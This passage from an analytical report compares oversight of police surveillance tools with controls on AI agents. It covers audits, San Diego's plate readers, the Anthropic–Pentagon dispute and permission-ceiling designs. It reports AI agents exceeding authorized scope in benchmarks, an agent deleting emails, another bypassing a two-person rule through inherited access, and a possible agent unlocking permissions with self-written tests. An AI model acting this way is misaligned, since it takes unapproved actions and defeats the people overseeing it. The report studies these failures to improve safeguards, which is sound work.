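These gaps are more informative than the headline figures because the same people answered both questions, so an unusual sample can't easily explain the difference. However, the two questions in each row aren't exact equivalents, since a company could know what its agents can access without having a formal policy about it.

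All of these figures are weak evidence of how agents behave. Cequence and Syskit have a commercial interest in finding that companies need better controls. An executive from the security company Illumio comments on the survey that Zorz describes and suggests a remedy. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as "out of scope". Companies that monitor their agents closely will notice more incidents than companies that don't, which may report none.

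Managers may not know what their own staff do, either. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies, 32% of whom believed that people in their company used AI in ways the compliance team would not approve of. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app, adding, "I understand the security implications."

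### The audits side by side

Comparing the audits requires knowing how auditors chose their cases. *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that officers in Suffolk County, New York, had not followed body camera rules in more than half of the internal affairs investigations reviewed by the county's Human Rights Commission. Internal affairs investigates suspected misconduct, so if officers who break one rule are more likely to break others, the violation rate in ordinary encounters will be lower. The result is good evidence that officers often broke the camera rules in cases that led to an investigation, but it does little to show how often they break them on a normal shift.

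The last column of the table shows whether suspicion or public concern influenced the choice.

| Who examined what | Number examined | Result | Chosen because of suspected trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California State Auditor, plate readers | 4 agencies | None had a complete policy or had audited searches | Unclear, but not a random sample |
| University of Washington, plate readers | 22 agencies' logs of outside searches | Border Patrol searched at least 10 without their explicit approval | Partly, as the study was looking for immigration searches |
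| Homeland Security inspector general, cell-site simulators | 2 federal agencies | Neither always followed the rules | Unclear |
| Journalists and a privacy researcher, New Orleans face alerts | 1 department | Police bypassed the official procedure for two years | Yes |
| Austin city auditor, plate readers | 1 department | Officers generally followed the policy | No sign of it |
| DeKalb County, Georgia, plate readers | 1 department | 8 employees suspended | No, a routine audit |
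| McDonough, Georgia, plate readers | 32 searches | All judged legitimate | Yes, police had flagged them |
| Christensen, Danish plate readers | 51.6 million scans without a match | 99.99% kept for the period meant for special cases | No |
| New York City Department of Investigation, all surveillance policies, 2022 | 36 policies | Published, but most too general to audit | No |
| New York City Department of Investigation, new tools, May 2024 | 5 tools | 4 introduced by the right route, none fully described | Partly, after public criticism |
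| New York City Department of Investigation, drones, December 2024 | 2 policies | 1 sufficient, flights not testable | Partly, because of public concern |
| New York inspector general, facial recognition, 2026, as reported by CaraComp | About 26,000 analyses | About a third without a supervisor's review | Partly, because of public concern |
| Suffolk County commission, body cameras, reported by O'Keeffe | Internal affairs investigations | Rules not followed in more than half | Yes |
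| Madatha, agent configuration files | 6,145 files | 31 declared permissions | No |
| AuthorizationBench, AI agents | 6,864 test runs | Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% | Yes, each task contained a known risk |
| DelegationBench, explicit rules | 3 models | Scores of at least 97% | No, but a designed test |
| Overeager-Gen, tasks with a stated scope | 76 tasks, each with 3 models | Scope exceeded in 0% to 3.9% | Yes, researchers picked the tasks |

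Averaging these results would be meaningless because some count agencies, while others count policies, tools, searches, investigations or test runs. One unauthorized search is enough to put a Washington police department among the ten, even if thousands of its other searches were proper. The New York figure counts individual analyses, and a missing review is a different failing from an unauthorized search.

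The police record probably looks worse than ordinary practice in some ways, because journalists and campaigners investigate departments after complaints, and a department that follows its policy seldom gets into the news. Many compliant agencies may never have been audited. Routine checks can also find misuse, as they did in DeKalb County, but the number of suspensions there is hard to interpret without the number of people who used the system.

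By contrast, missing records make every row of the table undercount expansions of scope, because those that left no log are omitted. New Orleans police did not track arrests that came from live face alerts, and few developers log what their agents do. Even where a log exists, an audit of it can't detect a request that an officer made by phone.

Studies of how cities approve surveillance tools, such as Crump's account of San Diego and Oakland, don't measure how often officers later obeyed the rules. Measuring that would require selecting agencies at random and having someone outside each agency check a random sample of its uses of the tools.

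### Four ways a policy can fail

Practice may exceed what the approver had in mind because no policy covered the point, as with the police robot in Dallas. Most of the agent files in Madatha's study had no formal list of permissions. Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, thinks companies put off writing limits because it is hard to know what a new agent needs and nobody wants to disrupt useful work. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

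A vague policy, such as the Danish rule that allowed plate readers for "police tasks", permits almost anything. An auditor may then report full compliance, or conclude that there is nothing to test, as New York's inspector general did in 2022.

Other policies are clear enough, but nobody checks whether people follow them. Plate searches at the four California agencies went unaudited, and about half of the companies in Zorz's survey could not audit every action their agents took.

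Finally, people sometimes knowingly break a clear rule. An officer who searches for a former partner more than 1,000 times can't plausibly think this is police work. More precise wording would not stop him, though regular checks might catch him sooner. Many breaches are harder to classify. A Suffolk officer who fails to turn on a camera may have forgotten, and a New York investigator who searches with a celebrity's photo may not know the policy. The word "knowingly" fits AI agents poorly. Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails after it had lost her instruction to ask first, so it was not disobeying an instruction it still had.

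The number of breaches a department records depends partly on how precise its policy is and whether it audits compliance. A department with no policy has no breaches to report, and one with a vague policy has few. If either writes a precise rule and starts auditing, its recorded breaches will probably rise, even if officers behave better than before. Some of the departments with the most recorded breaches may therefore control their systems comparatively well.

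## Which oversight mechanisms held

A written limit needs a person or software to enforce it. None of the eight mechanisms compared here held everywhere. Most successes came when someone other than the user could see what the system was doing and could stop it.

### Court orders and warrants

A warrant requirement makes police persuade a judge before they use a tool, and a ruling in one case can change the rules for later ones. After the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in S. and Marper, Britain changed its law and destroyed more than seven million DNA samples. In Maryland, State v. Andrews required a warrant for cell-site simulators, though a later ruling limited its effect. In 2026 a court refused to let federal officers run a simulator continuously for a month.

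Judges can only limit what they know about. Baltimore's judges signed orders that did not mention that police would imitate a phone mast, so their approval was not a real check. The effect of a ruling also depends on its grounds. The Bridges ruling faulted the rules for live face scanning, not the scanning itself, and British police have since scanned more people. People also can't challenge a search they never learn about.

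### Approval by elected bodies

If a council has to vote before police buy or use a tool, the public gets a chance to object. This worked in San Francisco, where a state law forced the supervisors to decide on armed robots before police had used one. But a council can be misinformed about what it is buying, and it has little control over systems that others run, as New Orleans found with Project NOLA's cameras. San Diego has tested council approval for a decade, during which it has had two camera networks and two shutdowns.

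In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which would provide residents with information about traffic and available parking. The city's Sustainability Department proposed the project. Lilly Irani, a professor and member of the coalition that fought the cameras, wrote in Voice of San Diego that the council approved it "with little investigation" because the city presented it as environmental sensors.

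Police took more than a year to realize that about 3,000 of the streetlights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* history reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. In 2018 police began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a deadly shooting at a fried chicken restaurant. Irani wrote that police drew up their own rules for access. The cameras' use had expanded from parking to murder investigations, apparently without a new vote. The footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

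San Diego turned the cameras off in late summer 2020 after protests. San Diego Reader reported that the city then spent two years on an ordinance to prevent another such surprise, and that a last-minute police request for changes delayed it further. The ordinance, which passed in 2022, requires a Privacy Advisory Board to review every new or existing surveillance technology and the council to approve it. The city must then evaluate each one every year.

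Departments had one year to put their existing tools through this process. As the deadline approached in 2023, no tool had completed it, and the city gave departments three more years, according to Cities Today. Without the extension, they would probably have had to stop using technology they relied on every day.

In August 2023, the council approved the cameras' return under the new ordinance, allowing police to put them on 500 streetlights along with license plate readers. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reported that this was the first major approval since the ordinance passed and that many of the activists who had fought the first network objected again. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's draft memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, recommended rejection because police had left out critical information that the ordinance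 required.

The council amended the ordinance in 2024 but kept the yearly review. At the December 2025 review, it approved 54 police surveillance policies in nearly six hours, or less than seven minutes each. It passed 52 of them unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). It approved the plate readers 5–3. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reported that the privacy board had advised police to stop using the readers unless the department adopted dozens of new rules, and that police agreed to accept or consider most of these.

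Support collapsed within a year. A council committee voted in October 2026 to end the use of Flock's readers. It then emerged that the police department's Internal Affairs unit had used them to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Police said Internal Affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that the policy allowed this. But the City of San Diego's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (2023), which announced the original approval, gave the purpose as "to investigate and solve crimes". A press release isn't the policy, so police may have been right about the rules, but the city had described a narrower purpose to the public.

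On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to withdraw permission for the plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras, while renewing dozens of other tools. Three members who had supported the readers in 2025 had changed their minds, which made the majority large enough to override a veto, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). By noon the next day, the only officers who still had access were two administrators closing the system down. That Friday, Flock said it had disconnected its services, and the city was working with the company to delete any data that police had not already saved as evidence.

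The yearly review mattered because it gave the council a regular occasion to withdraw permission without a new law or a lawsuit. But the same readers had passed the review 11 months earlier, and shutting them down also took a scandal and a large public campaign. The latest shutdown is only weeks old, and the previous one lasted about three years before the council approved new cameras.

Councils can also narrow a program without ending it. In March 2026, San Jose's council voted unanimously to keep its license plate readers but scale back parts of the system, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Nearby Mountain View ended its contract.

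### Access logs read by outsiders

Outsiders can compare a log with the rules and publish what they find. Such findings helped persuade several Washington cities to turn off their license plate readers, and a resident's records request led Pflugerville, Texas, to cover its cameras.

Outside review works only if a log is kept, the law makes it public, the reasons entered in it are informative, and the city is willing to act on what reviewers find. Norfolk's logs contained thousands of uninformative reasons, but the city kept its cameras and won in court. Chula Vista published records of its drone flights, and the program kept growing.

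Outsiders rarely read records of what AI agents do, because few developers log their agents' actions and no public records law covers files on a programmer's laptop.

### Internal audits

Internal auditors can see records that outsiders may never get, and they can act quickly. Routine checks led to suspensions in DeKalb County and a dismissal in Little Rock. Henrico County, Virginia, removed its fire marshals' access after comparing its list of users with state law.

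An internal audit can miss a use that the department considers proper. San Diego's police chief said in December 2025 that the department had expanded its auditing, but the department defended the use that turned the council against its license plate readers. More auditing would not have flagged that use if the auditors interpreted the policy as the department did.

Independent oversight doesn't guarantee a narrower scope either. New York's inspector general works outside the police department, but the drone audit mostly led the department to rewrite its policy to match how it was already flying drones.

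### Technical limits and defaults

A technical limit prevents an action, unlike a default, which users can change. Technical limits, supported by regulation, kept plate readers in Danish environmental zones from being used for general surveillance. Oklahoma City appears to have kept Draft One's default restriction to minor incidents, but Boulder turned that restriction off.

Whether a limit holds depends mostly on who can remove it. Many Claude Code users turned off approval prompts because they controlled the setting. Amazon's two-person rule instead failed because the Kiro agent had inherited access that bypassed it. Claude Code's auto mode stops many risky actions, but users can still choose another mode.

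### Expiry dates

When a permission has an expiry date, access ends unless someone renews it. The Los Angeles police stopped using Flock by letting their contract expire, though their complaint was about false alerts, not wider use.

Expiry dates fail when stopping would be disruptive and an extension is easy. San Diego extended its deadline for existing tools before any had passed review, and Danish police treated almost all their plate scans as special cases that they could keep for longer. Software can end access automatically, as the expiring permissions in CreepScope did, though that was only in a small simulated test. Safeguards can expire too. A federal court can enforce Detroit's limits on arrests after a face match only until 2028.

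### Supplier limits and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can refuse to sell a feature or forbid certain uses in its contract. Axon kept face matching off its body cameras for six years, then began testing it. Flock let customers limit data sharing but, according to the Institute for Justice, breached its contract with Boston by opening the city's data to outside agencies.

In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to remove Anthropic's limits on how it could use the AI model Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department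 had asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, he wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".

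The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the bans on these uses would have restricted the department little in practice. The disagreement was over who decides which uses are allowed. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its military acts. But "lawful" is a loose limit if the law does not yet address what the technology can do, and the government can change both the law and its own policy.

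The sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, a Defense Department official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

On February 26 Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The label is meant to protect military systems from sabotage, and no American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

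Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different statutes, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, based on three earlier cases.

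Anthropic did not give up its two bans, but they were weak as oversight. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used Claude, so it would not have known if someone had broken them. The department could also switch to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

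The dispute may discourage other suppliers from setting limits on use. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If that reading is right, a company that refuses a use could be labeled a supply chain risk as well as lose the contract.

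### Refusing the output

King County's prosecutors did not control which software police bought, but they could refuse AI-drafted reports, which made the software much less useful. Judges do something similar when they exclude evidence, as one did in Baltimore when a sergeant would not explain how police had found a stolen phone.

An outsider's refusal to cooperate can work without access to the system or its settings, but only if the system's users need that cooperation and the outsider can recognize the system's output. It would not have stopped the officers who tracked their former partners, because they did not need to show anyone the results.

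### Designs for AI agents

Two proposals for AI agents resemble police oversight. One would set an upper limit on an agent's permissions at the start, as a statute can. The other would review those permissions while the agent works, much as San Diego's council does each year.

Zhaoxi Zhang designed the fixed ceiling for agents that change after the user has approved them. The user sets the ceiling, B, which is every effect the agent may ever have under that permission. Only part of it is active at first. When the agent asks for a new set of permissions, a separate monitor allows at most the part that lies inside the ceiling:

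active permissions = requested permissions ∩ B

A user might set a ceiling that lets an agent read a project, edit its files and upload changes to a test copy, with only reading and editing active at first. If the agent later asks to upload changes and to release the software to customers, the monitor can activate uploading once the agreed evidence arrives. It can't allow the release, however well the agent has performed, because the release is outside the ceiling and only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling.

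The user also lists the changes that can be made to the agent without suspending its permission. If the agent switches to a model that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the permission, even without a request for extra permissions. A rule like this would have required a new decision in Denmark when police began using a more sensitive DNA test.

Zhang proves in three steps that the agent can't exceed the ceiling, B. An action's effects must fall within those the monitor predicts, which must fall within the active permissions, which must fall within B. The proof assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action, that it never underestimates an action's effects, and that the agent can't tamper with it. The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If the monitor approves a setup script without detecting that the script deletes files, the first step fails.

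The proof also guarantees only that an agent's permissions never exceed the upper limit, B. If an agent can produce the evidence that unlocks more permissions, for instance by passing tests it wrote itself, a manipulated agent could unlock everything in B. A tighter guarantee needs evidence from outside the agent, such as an independent evaluator's assessment or a new signature from the user. Zhang presents a design and a proof but no experiment.

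*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* combines a ceiling on an agent's permissions with ongoing reassessment. The system tracks the evidence that justifies each permission and checks whether that evidence still applies. Suppose tests showed that a trading agent was safe in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the tests no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's trading limit or require a person's approval, even though the agent has not changed.

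Each change in permissions gets a new version number, so the software can catch queued actions that were authorized under earlier permissions. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and version 42 then lowers the agent's limit, the software rejects the order just before it reaches the broker. A plain approval prompt doesn't protect against changes in conditions between the click and the action.

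This design has been tested only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. Those tests show that the software applied its rules as intended in one field, but not that it prevents harm. According to the paper, a written requirement doesn't protect anyone if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it.

The evidence is stronger for simpler measures, such as auto mode and clear statements of scope, although neither comes with a guarantee like Zhang's.

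### When tight limits drive users away

One objection to tight limits is that they make a system less useful, so people switch them off or go around them. New Orleans police did this when they relied on Lagarde's alerts instead of the official face search, and so did the Claude Code users who turned off approval prompts. Zhang accepts that a narrow, fixed permission eventually stops a useful agent from finishing its work, or leads to so many requests that users tire of them.

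But tight limits don't have to be tiresome. In the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, stating the scope precisely also reduced needless blocks. The objection applies most to limits that interrupt people often, and much less to those that work in the background, such as a sandbox or a permission that expires when its task is done.

Zhang proposes setting a high ceiling on permissions while keeping the active permissions narrow. This reduces interruptions, but a higher ceiling weakens the guarantee. Someone still has to judge how much the agent might reasonably need, which is also the hard part of writing a police policy.

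A limit is sometimes worth having even when it means losing a useful tool. San Diego's police had used the streetlight readers in hundreds of investigations, including homicides and attempted kidnappings. That total doesn't show how many of the cases they would have solved without the readers, but they probably wouldn't have solved all of them. The council gave up the readers because it no longer trusted how police used them.

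### Ratings and the cases behind them

The counts below are not success rates, because they include only cases that left records, several cases are still developing, and one city can appear under more than one mechanism.

| Mechanism | Held | Partly held, unclear or too early | Failed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders and warrants | 2: British DNA samples, month-long simulator request | 3: State v. Andrews, Detroit settlement, federal simulator rules | 2: Baltimore's early simulator orders, Bridges | Mixed, better when judges know how the tool works (7 cases) |
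| Approval by elected bodies | 2: San Francisco robots, Austin plate readers | 3: San Diego, San Jose, Mountain View | 4: New Orleans face alerts, San Francisco and Austin face searches, Danish DNA database | Mixed, weak when somebody else runs the system (9 cases) |
| Access logs read by outsiders | 2: Washington cities, Pflugerville | 1: officers whom reporters traced in three states | 2: Norfolk, Chula Vista | Good at exposing misuse, less reliable at stopping it (5 cases) |
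| Internal audits | 4: DeKalb County, Little Rock, Henrico County, Austin | 1: San Diego | 2: four California agencies without audits, New Orleans police review | Fairly good against clear breaches, if somebody does them (7 cases) |
| Technical limits and defaults | 2: Danish environmental zones, Draft One in Oklahoma City | 2: auto mode, Flock's search filter | 3: Draft One in Boulder, Claude Code's prompts, Amazon's two-person rule | Mixed, weak when users can remove them (7 cases) |
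| Expiry dates | 0 | 2: Los Angeles contract, CreepScope simulation | 2: San Diego's deadline, Danish plate scans | Unproven, more promising when automatic (4 cases) |
| Supplier limits | 0 | 2: Axon body cameras, Anthropic | 1: Flock in Boston | Weak, since the supplier can change its mind or the buyer can leave (3 cases) |
| Refusing the output | 1: King County | 1: excluded phone evidence in Baltimore | 0 | Promising, but with very little evidence (2 cases) |
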